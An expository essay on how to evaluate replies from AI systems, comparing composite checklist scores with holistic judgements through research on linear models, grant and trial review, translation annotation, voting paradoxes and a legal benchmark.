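When the true values of ten features correlate at .3 (ρ), averaging their scores multiplies the ratio of true variance to error variance by 3.7 if the scoring errors are unrelated, but by only 0.8 if the errors correlate at .4 (r). In the second case, the average separates good replies from bad ones less reliably than a single score separates them on its own feature.

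A judge who weighs the features in her head presumably averages out some of the same errors, but she adds new ones if she weighs the features differently from one reply to the next. The formula doesn't cover her case, so only experiments can show whether a sum does better than she does.

### Experts who supply the parts

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that a formula usually combines information better than an expert does. In his view, experts are good at knowing what to look for and at recording it, but bad at combining what they record into an overall judgement.

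His most striking example is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn. Expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. All the patients died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each patient had lived. The correlations were virtually zero, and some were in the wrong direction. A statistical model using the same coded features did predict survival.

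The doctors rated the parts first, so they had just written down the useful information when they gave overall ratings that didn't reflect it. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because the model's weights came from the survival times, while the doctors had to supply their own. They were also rating severity, which isn't quite the same as forecasting survival.

Other studies that Dawes reviewed didn't give the formula the advantage of fitted weights. The table uses correlations to show how well four methods predicted an outcome. The "model of the judge" is a formula that imitates a judge's ratings by giving each piece of information the weight it seemed to have for that judge.

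| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by other Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
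| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

The models beat the judges they imitated, which suggests that judges apply their own policies inconsistently. But random weights did about as well as the models, as long as every weight had the right sign. So the judges contributed mainly by knowing which things were relevant and whether more of each was good or bad, while their sense of how much each thing mattered added very little.

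There is a mathematical reason why a plain sum does well. If each of k features has a correlation of c with the outcome and ρ with every other feature, their sum correlates with the outcome at

kc / √(k + k(k – 1)ρ)

For ten features with c and ρ both at .3, this comes to .49, well above what any of them achieves alone.

The evidence has weak spots. The admissions committee's figure of .19 comes from only 23 students. Dawes also knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies correctly 74% of the time and the models of them were right 72% of the time. A reanalysis that rescaled the financial ratios reversed this result, and a single ratio, assets to liabilities, was right 80% of the time.

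A composite score also lets one group decide what matters and another judge the facts. When Denver was arguing about new police ammunition in the 1970s, both sides backed particular bullets. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead had policymakers name the qualities that mattered (stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders) and ballistics experts rate each bullet on them. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the three qualities counted equally. The winning bullet was better at stopping people and less likely to injure them than the one in use, and the city adopted it. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any weights would have picked one of those eight. In the same way, doctors could answer the twelve questions about ibuprofen while patients helped to set the weights.

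### Agreement, and what people prefer

None of these studies asked people to judge scientific work, and NIH gave that as its reason for refusing to replace overall ratings of grant proposals with separate ones. To address this, Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, had people at scientific conventions rate talks either once overall or on each of five criteria. In four of six sessions, raters agreed with each other more when they used the five criteria, and three of those differences were significant. In a second study, with posters, agreement was again higher with the criteria, but the difference was not significant.

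The error formula predicts this, since an average of five ratings should contain less noise than a single rating. But the result doesn't show that the ratings were more accurate. If the five criteria leave out what makes a talk important, all the raters will leave it out too, and they will agree more as a result.

*Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) compared the methods in three more studies, two about colleges and one about job applicants. In the college studies, combined ratings of the separate characteristics followed the four facts given about each college more closely than overall ratings did. That test almost automatically favours a composite score, because it measures how much of a rating a weighted sum of the four facts can explain. A rater who thought two facts mattered only in combination would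 have done badly on it.

A better test used each participant's own choices between pairs of colleges. Rankings from the combined ratings matched those choices more closely than overall ratings did when participants rated 10 colleges, but not when they rated 60.

Participants in all three studies still preferred giving overall ratings, "despite their statistical inferiority". One explanation the researchers tested is gamesmanship, meaning that an overall rating makes it easier for judges to count things that appeal to them but shouldn't matter. Separate ratings of the job applicants generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant information, which fits this explanation. But people may also like overall ratings because these let them count things that should matter but aren't on the form.

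### The dangerous dose

Suppose a third AI system answers the question about ibuprofen. Its answer, Reply D (C already stands for the composite score), is well written and well sourced, and it mentions that the drugs can interact. But it recommends the usual maximum dose for a healthy adult, which in this example is dangerous for the person asking. Reply D fails only the question about harm and gets eleven yeses, while Reply A, which is safe, has eight. D therefore gets the higher composite score, although any sensible judge would pick A.

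D even scores a point on the checklist for the sentence that makes it dangerous, because that sentence counts as a "yes" to "Does it give a dose limit?"

The obvious fix is to change the weights. Tripling the weights of the questions about the interaction and about harm put Reply A ahead of Reply B, but it leaves Reply D ahead of A by 13 to 12. If only the harm question is reweighted, with a new weight of w, A scores 7 + w and D scores 11, so A wins when w is above 4. To guarantee that other merits can never outweigh a dangerous recommendation, w has to be above 11.

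Such a large weight gives up much of what averaging was supposed to achieve. When errors are unrelated, the error variance of a weighted average is

s² × (w1² + … + wk²) / (w1 + … + wk)²

which is 0.083 for twelve equal weights and an s² of 1. If the question about harm counts 12 and the others count 1 each, it is 0.29, about three and a half times as much. One mistaken answer about harm can now decide the result.

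Dawes found that weights mattered so little because he was measuring how well a formula ranks many cases. If the twelve answers are unrelated and vary equally, the equal-weights and triple-weights scores correlate at .87, so they would look nearly interchangeable in a study like his. But they still lead to different choices between replies A and B. Two critics complained in 1978 that correlations ignore how serious different mistakes are. Dawes replied that they hadn't said how serious the mistakes were, and that most decisions only require choosing the better options. That's a fair reply about graduate admissions, but the harm from dangerous medical advice is easy to identify.

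He also describes a hospital that stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made "obvious errors", although no clinician was known to do better. A formula can make fewer mistakes than a judge and still make some that no judge would make. Whether to keep it depends on how bad those mistakes are, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

An evaluator could instead use a veto, so that any reply that fails the question about harm loses, regardless of its total score. This is simpler than a weight of 12 and easier to explain. One of Elhassan and colleagues' rankings of medical answers works much like this.

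However, each added veto raises the chance of rejecting a faultless reply. If judges wrongly answer no 5% of the time, independently on each question, a single veto rejects 5% of faultless replies, four reject 19% and twelve reject 46%. A veto also gives no winner when both replies fail. If the evaluator then goes back to the total, the more dangerous reply may win.

What the veto question asks also matters. A narrow question, such as whether the dose is within the usual limit, would let Reply D pass. "Does it avoid advice that could harm this person?" would rule D out, but almost any advice about medicines could harm somebody, so the judge has to consider how likely and how serious the harm is, and whether the benefits justify it. The veto works because it leaves much of the overall judgement to her.

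### Sadler's case against preset criteria

Sadler (2009) argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that better lists and formulas can't solve this problem. He writes about university assignments with no single right answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations.

He argues that any list of criteria is only a sample. Published lists for essays usually have between 6 and 12 criteria, but he once collected more than 50 from such lists and could have found more. Some essays will depend on a quality that the teacher's list leaves out. The teacher may notice it and realise that it is crucial, but grading on it would break an implicit promise to students that only the published criteria count. Teachers may also recognise some qualities that they can't put into words.

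Adding scores is also a problem because it lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on any other. Sadler suspects that teachers often think in other ways. They may require a minimum on every criterion, let one outstanding quality earn the top grade by itself, or respond to combinations of criteria. Six criteria form 15 pairs and more than 40 larger combinations, and the usual marking scheme leaves out all of them. The twelve ibuprofen questions form 66 pairs, including the one that matters for Reply D, where giving a dose limit is a merit only if the dose is safe.

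He proposes a demanding test for any list of criteria. Nobody should be able to find an outstanding piece of work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or a mediocre one that does. An evaluator of AI systems could run the second half of this test by paying someone to try to write a bad reply that gets a yes on all twelve questions.

Sadler also describes how many teachers, when the total disagrees with their overall impression, adjust the scores for the separate criteria until the total matches. An earlier review had described beginners who decided on a total first and then divided the points among the criteria. When judges do this, the composite score that the evaluator reports is really the overall verdict, and the separate scores share its error. In the error formula, r approaches 1, and ten scores become no more accurate than one.

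His evidence comes from conversations with academics, so it shows that these things happen but not how often. It also relies on teachers' confidence in their overall impressions, and Einhorn's doctors may have been just as confident in theirs.

Sadler answers that studies of formulas had an independent outcome, such as survival, against which to check both methods. An essay grade has no such outcome, so nobody can show that a formula gets closer to the right grade. This is a good point, but nobody can show that overall marking gets closer either. He says the fuller appraisal is the truer one, which assumes that whatever else a teacher takes into account improves the grade. But Sadler himself lists tiredness, the quality of the previous essay and personal knowledge of the student among the things that distort overall marks.

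The quality of a medical reply is only partly checkable. Specialists can establish whether a dose is dangerous, but no later event will show whether Reply A was better than Reply B overall. The case for a formula is therefore strongest for the part of quality that someone can check.

### Keeping a verdict after the parts

Many organisations collect answers to sub-questions and then ask a person for the overall verdict, but they differ in how much freedom they give that person.

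NIH gives reviewers the most discretion. In *Scoring & Summary Statements*, its infectious disease institute, NIAID, tells applicants that reviewers weigh the criteria as they see fit and that the overall impact score isn't a sum or mean of the criterion scores. An application that combines several projects can score better than the average of its parts because the projects strengthen one another. Sadler says a sum misses this sort of combination.

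Only the reviewers assigned to an application score the separate criteria. The other members of the panel hear the discussion, can see those scores, and privately give only an overall score. Much of the final average can therefore come from people who never filled in the checklist. After the meeting, the assigned reviewers may change their criterion scores and critiques, for example to fit their overall scores, but they may not change the overall scores.

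NIH reviewers consider protections for human subjects, the treatment of animals and biohazards. They don't score these individually, but any of them can affect the overall score. Some problems also block an award until they are resolved. This veto operates outside the score, so NIH doesn't need to convert those problems into points of scientific merit.

This freedom allows the inconsistency Dawes described. Two reviewers can give identical criterion scores but different overall scores without breaking the rules. NIH's *Simplified Review Reviewer Guide to Evaluating Applications* (2025) asks reviewers to explain the basis for their scores and to concentrate on what drove their assessment. These explanations help readers follow the verdict, but they don't make reviewers weigh the criteria the same way.

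Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, gives its assessors much less discretion. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) explains how assessors use Cochrane's RoB 2 tool to judge whether a clinical trial result is trustworthy. They answer factual questions in five areas, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments and whether outcome data are missing. An algorithm turns the answers in each area into a proposed judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall judgement is the worst of the five, although some concerns in several areas can also make it high risk. Assessors should check the proposals and may override any of them if they explain why.

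Using the worst area's rating as the overall rating is a veto rule. It makes sense here because measuring outcomes well doesn't make a trial with badly flawed randomisation trustworthy. But the rule is strict. If a trial has an 80% chance of low risk in each of the five areas, and the areas are independent, it has only a 33% chance of low risk overall. Assessors can use the override when a rule produces a silly result.

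Assessors can reject the algorithm's proposal, but accepting it takes less work because only a rejection needs a special explanation. Tired assessors may accept every proposal, and the algorithm will then in effect have replaced their judgement. Assessors also cannot add a sixth area, so a problem that fits none of the five has no proper place on the form.

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, propose a method between the two for business decisions such as buying a company. Decision makers choose a handful of key attributes in advance and score each one separately on the facts. They discuss the decision as a whole only once they can see all the scores together. The method has no formula, and the paper advises against explicit weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because they leave no room for interactions between the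 attributes. Two features deal with cases like Reply D. A "deal-breaker" such as accounting fraud ends the discussion at once, and the group evaluates make-or-break questions first.

The idea goes back to 1956, when Daniel Kahneman was designing interviews for the Israeli army. Interviewers' overall impressions had predicted recruits' success poorly, so he had them score six traits instead. A simple average of the six scores predicted success better than the old impressions had. Interviewers also made an intuitive prediction after scoring the traits, which was useful too, and combining it with the average worked best.

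If the combination beat the average alone, the interviewers' late intuition added information that the six scores lacked, so the checklist had not replaced their judgement. But the article gives no figures, and its main business example is a venture capital firm whose results will take years to assess. Einhorn's doctors also gave their overall rating after coding the parts, but it was useless as a predictor, so delaying the verdict is evidently not enough.

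This advice conflicts with that of Singer and LeMahieu, who wanted essay markers to give the overall score first so that the part scores wouldn't influence it. Kahneman and colleagues want the parts to inform the overall score. An evaluator who wants to know what people would think without a checklist should follow Singer and LeMahieu, while one who wants the best-informed verdict has some reason to follow Kahneman and colleagues.

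### Marked errors in translation

Machine translation offers a more direct comparison, because researchers have evaluated the same texts with an overall score, with a formula, and with an overall verdict given after judging the parts. Much of the work comes from the evaluation campaigns of WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), a paper on Google's automatic metrics, WMT's data for 2015 to 2023 include plain overall scores from 0 to 100, mostly from non-experts. Expert annotations under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) start in 2020 but cover only a few language pairs.

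An MQM annotator marks each error in a translation, classifies it (as an error of accuracy or style, for example) and rates its severity. She gives no overall verdict. A common formula then computes the score:

score = –5 × (major errors) – 1 × (minor errors)

Here the formula replaces the judge's overall verdict by design, and it has the weaknesses of any sum. A translated leaflet that gets the dose wrong once loses 5 points, while one with six clumsy phrases loses 6 and so scores lower. The score also depends on length. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues point out in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) that if a text with two major errors is repeated, its score falls from –10 to –20, although the translation is no worse.

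Their alternative, Error Span Annotation (ESA), keeps the marking but drops the classification and the formula. Annotators mark errors as major or minor, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. The marking comes first and is meant to shape the verdict. Kocmi and colleagues write that it primes annotators to score more accurately.

The test of ESA used English texts that 12 systems and one human translator had translated into German. The standard was an earlier set of careful MQM annotations from WMT. The 13 sets of translations form 78 pairs, and each method was scored on how many pairs it ranked in the same order as the standard. ESA and a new round of MQM both matched the standard on 74 pairs (94.9%), and a plain overall score did significantly worse. ESA used bilingual speakers and translators, while MQM needed specially trained professionals. The new MQM round should have had an advantage,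 because the standard was also calculated with an MQM formula.

Different people gave the plain overall scores and the ESA scores, so the test can't show how much marking errors improved anyone's verdict. Within ESA, though, Kocmi and colleagues could ignore the annotators' own scores and apply the MQM formula to the errors the annotators had marked. The formula ranked the systems less accurately than the annotators' scores did. The annotators were therefore better than the formula at combining the errors into a verdict, which is the opposite of what Dawes would lead us to expect.

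The formula may have done worse because it had few errors to count. In the first ESA run, annotators marked an average of 0.45 errors per passage, so at least 55% of passages had none. The formula gives all of those passages a score of zero, while an annotator can give one 95 and another 80. In the second run, a different group marked an average of 1.00 errors per passage. The annotators' own scores agreed with the standard at .227 in the first run and .250 in the second, compared with .170 and .236 for the formula. The gap was much smaller when the formula had more errors to count. Two runs are limited evidence, but they fit the view that the formula's main problem was missing information rather than a poor way of combining it. A checklist with twelve compulsory answers would not have so many blanks, but it could still omit the deciding feature.

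ESA also avoids one of Sadler's objections. Annotators mark anything that seems wrong without having to assign it to a listed category, so a problem that nobody foresaw can still count.

MQM and ESA both remain in use, and *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) calls them the dominant approaches. It notes that comparisons under ESA rest on the overall score, not on the marked errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that WMT's 2025 campaign produced ESA data for 14 language pairs in five domains. The paper also used new MQM annotations by professionals. MQM is still the better choice for diagnosis because its penalties can be grouped into separate scores, while an overall score cannot be broken down afterwards. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025), for example, describes splitting MQM penalties into one score for preserving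 the meaning and another for fluent writing.

The latest change is to show annotators several translations at once. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in Japanese translations of English material and then scored each translation, with one to four versions on the screen. Going from one version to three cut the average time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average difference between two annotators' scores from 20.0 to 17.0 points. WMT seems to be moving the same way, since *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) lists WMT's forthcoming 2026 findings under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

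Some of the time saved may have come from marking less, because annotators marked 1.9 errors per passage when they saw one version at a time and 1.5 when they saw three. The human translation's rank also changed, from fifth out of ten with one version on the screen to third with three. The marking instructions were the same in both cases, so even a verdict that follows careful error marking depends on what else the judge can see.

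## When majorities on the parts contradict the majority on the whole

A judge's overall verdict may differ from her composite score because she weighs the features differently or notices something that isn't on the checklist. But even if every judge's verdict follows exactly from her own answers, a panel of several judges can favour one reply on every sub-question and the other reply overall.

### Five judges and three features

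Suppose five judges compare two answers, A and B, to a new medical question. Each judge gives accuracy, safety and clarity equal weight, and so prefers the answer they think is better on at least two of the three.

| Judge | Accuracy | Safety | Clarity | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | B | B |
| 2 | B | A | B | B |
| 3 | B | B | A | B |
| 4 | A | A | A | A |
| 5 | A | A | A | A |
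| Majority | A, 3 to 2 | A, 3 to 2 | A, 3 to 2 | B, 3 to 2 |

A wins every feature and takes 9 of the 15 feature votes, but B wins the overall vote. Kelly (1989), in *The Ostrogorski Paradox*, gives the same table for two political candidates and three issues. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described the problem in 1976 and named it after Moisei Ostrogorski, who had warned against mixing many issues in one contest. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe published a related version the same year, so some writers call it Anscombe's paradox.

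The two counts differ because only the total of feature votes reflects each judge's margin. Judges 4 and 5 prefer A by three features to none, while the other three prefer B by only two to one. An evaluator who computed a composite score for each judge and then counted each composite as one vote would also find that B wins.

A conflict between pooled sub-question answers and pooled verdicts is therefore not evidence that the judges saw something the checklist missed. These five verdicts add no information to the sub-question answers, so the checklist has in effect replaced the judgement, yet the pooled results still conflict.

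A developer who follows the feature votes can end up worse off. Say she starts with B and makes it as accurate as A, changing nothing else. Judges 1, 4 and 5 prefer the new version. She then copies A's safety, which judges 2, 4 and 5 prefer, and finally A's clarity, which judges 3, 4 and 5 prefer. Each change had majority support, but together they turned B into A, which most of the panel likes less than the original B. Kelly proved that whenever this paradox occurs with three features, every mixture of the two answers loses to some other mixture. Collecting more comparisons from the same judges wouldn't produce a stable winner.

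The paradox needs a divided panel. If more than half of the judges prefer B, each of them favours A on less than half of the features. Even if all the others favour A on everything, A's share of the feature votes must be below

½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾

so an evaluator who sees that A took at least 75% of the feature votes knows that B can't have won overall. Carl Wagner published this rule in 1983. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, extended it to voters who give the issues different weights.

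### A reply that has to be accurate and safe

The next case involves a single reply, which is acceptable only if it is both accurate and safe.

| Judge | Accurate? | Safe? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each judge is consistent, but the panel has judged the reply accurate and safe, yet unacceptable overall. Legal scholars found this pattern in courts with several judges, for example in cases where a defendant might be liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. They called it the doctrinal paradox, and philosophers usually call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

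Majorities on the parts can even contradict a unanimous verdict on the whole. If a "no" on any of the twelve ibuprofen questions were enough to reject the reply, and three judges each found a different fault, every question would pass by at least 2 to 1 although all three judges had rejected the reply. Whether the panel should accept it depends on whether the faults are real. Voting on each question discards three correct findings if the faults are real but hard to spot, and corrects three errors if the judges were mistaken. If judges wrongly answer "no" to each question 5% of the time and all errors are independent, a single judge would reject 46% of faultless replies. Three judges would reject 44% by majority vote on the whole, but only 8% if they voted on each question first.

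### Why no voting rule avoids the problem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that replacing majority voting with some other voting rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, such as "accurate" and "safe", along with "both" and "not both". No rule for pooling their judgements can meet all of these conditions:

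- It works for every possible combination of answers, as long as each judge's own answers are complete and logically coherent (universal domain).
- It makes no difference which judge gave which set of answers (anonymity).
- The panel's position on a claim depends only on the judges' answers to that claim, and in the same way for every claim (systematicity).
- The panel takes a position on every claim (completeness), never accepts both a claim and its negation (consistency), and accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted (deductive closure).

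The table above is enough to prove the result for three judges. "Accurate", "safe" and "not both" have two supporters each, so under anonymity and systematicity the panel must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it must also accept "both", which follows from the first two and contradicts the third. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "both" because it rejected "not both", and it must then accept "accurate", which it also rejected.

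Every practical rule therefore gives something up. The table follows List and Pettit's analysis, except for the third row, which is inferred from their conditions.

| Rule | Condition given up |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on every question, including the overall one | Deductive closure, or else consistency |
| Majority vote on the parts, with the overall result worked out from them | Systematicity |
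| Majority vote on the overall question only | Completeness, since the panel has no position on the parts |
| One lead judge's answers count as the panel's | Anonymity |
| Discussion until the judges' answers line up | Universal domain |
| Accepting a claim only if nearly everyone supports it | Completeness |

Discussion can make a panel's majority answers coherent even if the judges still disagree. This happens if an odd number of judges could be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are at one end. The judge in the middle is then always in the majority, so the panel's answers match hers and are coherent because hers are. But discussion isn't guaranteed to produce such an ordering.

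With k questions, a panel is sure to be consistent if it accepts only claims that more than (k – 1)/k of the judges support. For twelve sub-questions and an overall question, that is more than 12 in 13, so a panel of 13 or fewer judges would have to be unanimous to accept any claim.

The theorem matters only where some rule ties the overall verdict to the parts. Pigozzi (2005) argues in *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making* that the discursive dilemma and Ostrogorski's paradox have a similar structure, but notes that only the dilemma is a logical inconsistency. "Better on every feature, but not preferred" is a contradiction only for people who have agreed that the answer with the most features wins. If judges can base the overall verdict on anything they like, a panel can report both results without contradicting itself, but it loses that freedom if the evaluator fixes in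 advance how the parts determine the verdict.

### Deciding by the parts or by the whole

The main argument for deciding by the parts is that it puts the panel's reasons on record. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, connect this to Pettit's view that citizens should be able to contest a decision by questioning the reasons for it. A developer who learns that a reply failed on safety can fix the problem or dispute the finding. If the panel rejects a reply that it has also called accurate and safe, she can't tell what to fix or dispute. A panel that decides by the parts also applies its stated standard every time, which makes its decisions easier to compare.

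On the other hand, two of the three judges in the example think the reply should not go out, but deciding by the parts would mean sending it. Deciding by the whole respects the conclusion each judge reached after considering everything, and it gives less power to whoever wrote the checklist. List and Pettit point out that no claims are naturally the premises, and people may disagree about which to settle first. A judge might be surer that a reply would hurt somebody than she is about which sentence would cause the harm.

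Judges can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* describes a "minimal liberal account" of politics, in which groups should decide only what to do and leave the reasons private. In an account at the other extreme, the group should decide the reasons collectively too. Evaluators who want diagnostic feedback are closer to the second position.

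Bovens and Rabinowicz also asked which method is more often right. In their model, a university department decides whether a colleague deserves tenure, which requires meeting a standard in both teaching and research. Each judge has the same chance of being right about each part, and all errors are independent. The table applies their formulas to a panel of three judges, assuming that candidates have an even chance of meeting each standard.

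| Judge's chance of being right on each part | Right result, by the parts | Right result, by the whole | Right for the right reasons, by the parts | Right for the right reasons, by the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 73% | 42% | 30% |
| 80% | 90% | 89% | 80% | 70% |

Deciding by the parts is always better at reaching the right result for the right reasons, because if most judges are right about both parts at once, most must be right about each part, but the reverse doesn't hold. Deciding by the whole can be slightly more accurate overall when judges are few or unreliable, or when few candidates meet the standards, because some mistakes still lead to the right verdict. For example, a judge who wrongly faults the teaching of a candidate whose research really is too weak still votes correctly to refuse tenure. A verdict that is right by luck may be good enough for deciding whether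 to release a reply, but it is useless to a developer who needs to know what to change.

People don't have a settled preference between the methods. Bonnefon, in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, asked 1,092 people about a seven-member committee deciding whether to move an employee to a new job. Four members thought she met the first criterion and four the second, but only two thought she met both. The share of people who preferred voting on the criteria separately ranged from 35% to 52%. Voting this way would give her the job, and people liked it more when the job was coveted than when nobody wanted it. The effect was small, but it is a good reason for evaluators to choose a pooling rule before they see which reply it favours.

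### Judges who weigh the features differently

So far the judges have agreed on how much each feature matters. Now suppose five judges agree on the facts but weigh them differently. They all find A safer and B clearer, but two give safety 90% of the weight and three give clarity 55%. B wins the overall vote 3 to 2. If an evaluator imposes the panel's average weights, safety gets 63% and A wins, while equal weights produce a tie.

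The judges in this example all give the same answers to the sub-questions, so their disagreement over what matters is visible only in their verdicts. Averaging their weights isn't obviously unfair, since it takes into account how strongly the two safety-minded judges feel. But it lets two judges outvote three, and the evaluator should know that this has happened.

A single set of weights can also lose information about who noticed what. For one feature, let w be the weight a judge gives it, and let x be 1 if she favours A on it and 0 if she favours B. Across the panel,

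average of (w × x) = (average w) × (average x) + covariance of w and x

The covariance is positive when the judges who care most about the feature also tend to favour A on it. Giving every judge the average weight removes that term. For example, two pharmacists on a panel of five might spot a danger in B and therefore give safety a weight of 0.8, while the other three see no danger, favour B on safety and give safety a weight of 0.2. A's average credit for safety is 0.32 with the judges' own weights, but falls to about 0.18 when everyone is given the average weight of 0.44. Averaging shifts some of the pharmacists' extra weight, which reflected their knowledge of the danger, to judges who lacked that knowledge.

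Dawes found that judges' own weights added very little to predictions, so some of the variation in weights may be noise. Shared weights remove this noise along with any real differences between judges. An evaluator could also ask judges how much each feature matters to them and calculate each judge's composite score with her own weights. This seems feasible, because people who chose between rental homes in a study by Morris and colleagues reported their weights fairly accurately. Some websites that match voters with parties, such as Smartvote, already let users say how important each issue is.

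Different weights also make it harder to find a compromise. Baharav and colleagues call an option majority-supported if at least as many voters agree as disagree with it on issues that carry most of their own weight. When everyone uses the same weights, at least one majority-supported option always matches the majority's choice on issues that carry more than half of the weight. When the group uses even two different sets of weights, every majority-supported option may conflict with the majority on almost everything that matters. For a developer, that would mean no mixture of two replies could satisfy both the feature votes and the judges.

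### How often the results conflict

If five judges tossed coins to choose between two answers on three features, Ostrogorski's paradox would occur in 480 of the 32,768 possible outcomes, or 1.5%. Kelly's simulations gave the same figure. The frequency rose to 3.6% with 21 voters, but stayed below 1% with seven issues. In *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, Gehrlein and Merlin (2021) put the chance below 2% for three issues and a large electorate, evidently using different assumptions about voters. So a complete reversal should be rare for long checklists with equal weights.

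The discursive dilemma is more common. If three judges decided each of two required parts by coin toss, it would arise 9% of the time, and adding judges can make it more likely. Suppose 65% of all judges would call a reply accurate, 65% would call it safe, and the two opinions are unrelated. Only 42% would then accept the reply, so a large panel would almost certainly have majorities approving each part and a majority rejecting the whole. With two required parts, this happens whenever support for each is between 50% and 71%. With twelve, it can happen even when support for each is as high as 94%. In *The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes*, Liu and Xia (2022) proved for a wide range of conditions that the chance either vanishes as the group grows or remains substantial, depending on how opinions are distributed.

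In practice, raters' answers to different sub-questions tend to be related, which usually makes the dilemma less likely. With the halo effect, for example, the majorities on different parts contain mostly the same people.

The dilemma occurred in the US Supreme Court justices' votes in *Arizona v. Fulminante*, a 1991 case about a coerced confession. Evaluation data sets in which anyone has demonstrated either paradox are much harder to find. Liu and Xia say that a lack of data has held back empirical work on the dilemma, and Kelly wrote that real votes almost never contain enough information to detect Ostrogorski's paradox. Petrova and colleagues' rankings of AI models contain no reversal at the top, since the same model led all of them.

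If A wins every feature and B wins overall, the judges may have noticed a strength of B's that the checklist left out, or their case may be like that of the five judges in the first table. Published totals aren't enough to tell which; somebody has to compare each judge's verdict with her own answers. Evaluations that ask the same judges for both sub-question answers and a verdict collect the data needed for this comparison.

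## What a composite score and an overall verdict each measure

Comparing each judge's verdict with her own sub-question answers shows whether the two conflict, but not which better reflects quality. That depends on construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures the quality the evaluator wants to measure.

A measurement can miss part of what it is meant to measure. A composite score does this if no sub-question covers whether a reply shows awareness that the person was frightened. Sadler's complaint that every list of criteria is only a sample is about this failure. A measurement can also pick up something irrelevant, as an overall verdict does if judges favour the longer reply, or as sub-question answers do under the halo effect.

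Agreement between judges rules out neither failure. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of three unrelated parts: true quality with variance q, a liking for length that all the judges share with variance i, and the judge's own random error with variance e. Then

correlation between two judges = (q + i) / (q + i + e)

correlation between one judge and true quality = √(q / (q + i + e))

If all three variances are 1, the judges correlate at .67 with each other and at .58 with true quality. Without the liking for length, they would agree less but be more accurate, correlating at .50 with each other and .71 with quality. The other failure, an incomplete checklist, can be even harder to see. If the checklist covers only half of the variance in quality, judges who answer every sub-question perfectly agree completely but correlate with quality at only .71, and adding more judges doesn't raise that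 correlation.

### Lawyers with and without a checklist

Evaluators therefore need a standard other than agreement, and one is hard to find for work like a legal brief. Court results are unsuitable because a strong brief can lose when the facts are bad. In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues instead produced legal work at three intended levels of quality and tested which evaluation method ranked it in the intended order.

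The 30 tasks came from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote the answers and was told to make each one "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. An experienced lawyer found the differences between the answers realistic. The differences were also fairly subtle, as another AI model, GPT-5.4, preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one to the intermediate one in 67.

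The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer at each level and either scored all three on a checklist that legal experts had written for that task, or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. The second method, which computes a ranking from many such choices, is called comparative judgement. The lawyers alternated between methods from task to task and gave 1,539 checklist scores and 1,530 preferences in total.

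| | Comparative judgement | Checklist scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in which the higher-quality answer came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | .908 | .150 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The gap in the rank correlations looks enormous because they come from pooling many judgements. Each kind of pair in each task received 17 preferences on average. With 17 independent judgements, the majority will be right 93% of the time if each has a 66.9% chance of being right, but only 64% of the time if each has a 54.2% chance. The second row is more relevant to an evaluator who can pool many judges, and the first, where the advantage is about 13 points, to one who has a single judge.

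The checklists did badly mainly because both answers got the same points in about three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion. Even when an excellent answer was compared with an intermediate one, the excellent answer scored higher on 14.1% of criteria and lower on 10.5%. The checklists had 13 criteria on average, so if each were worth one point, the excellent answer would lead by only about half a point.

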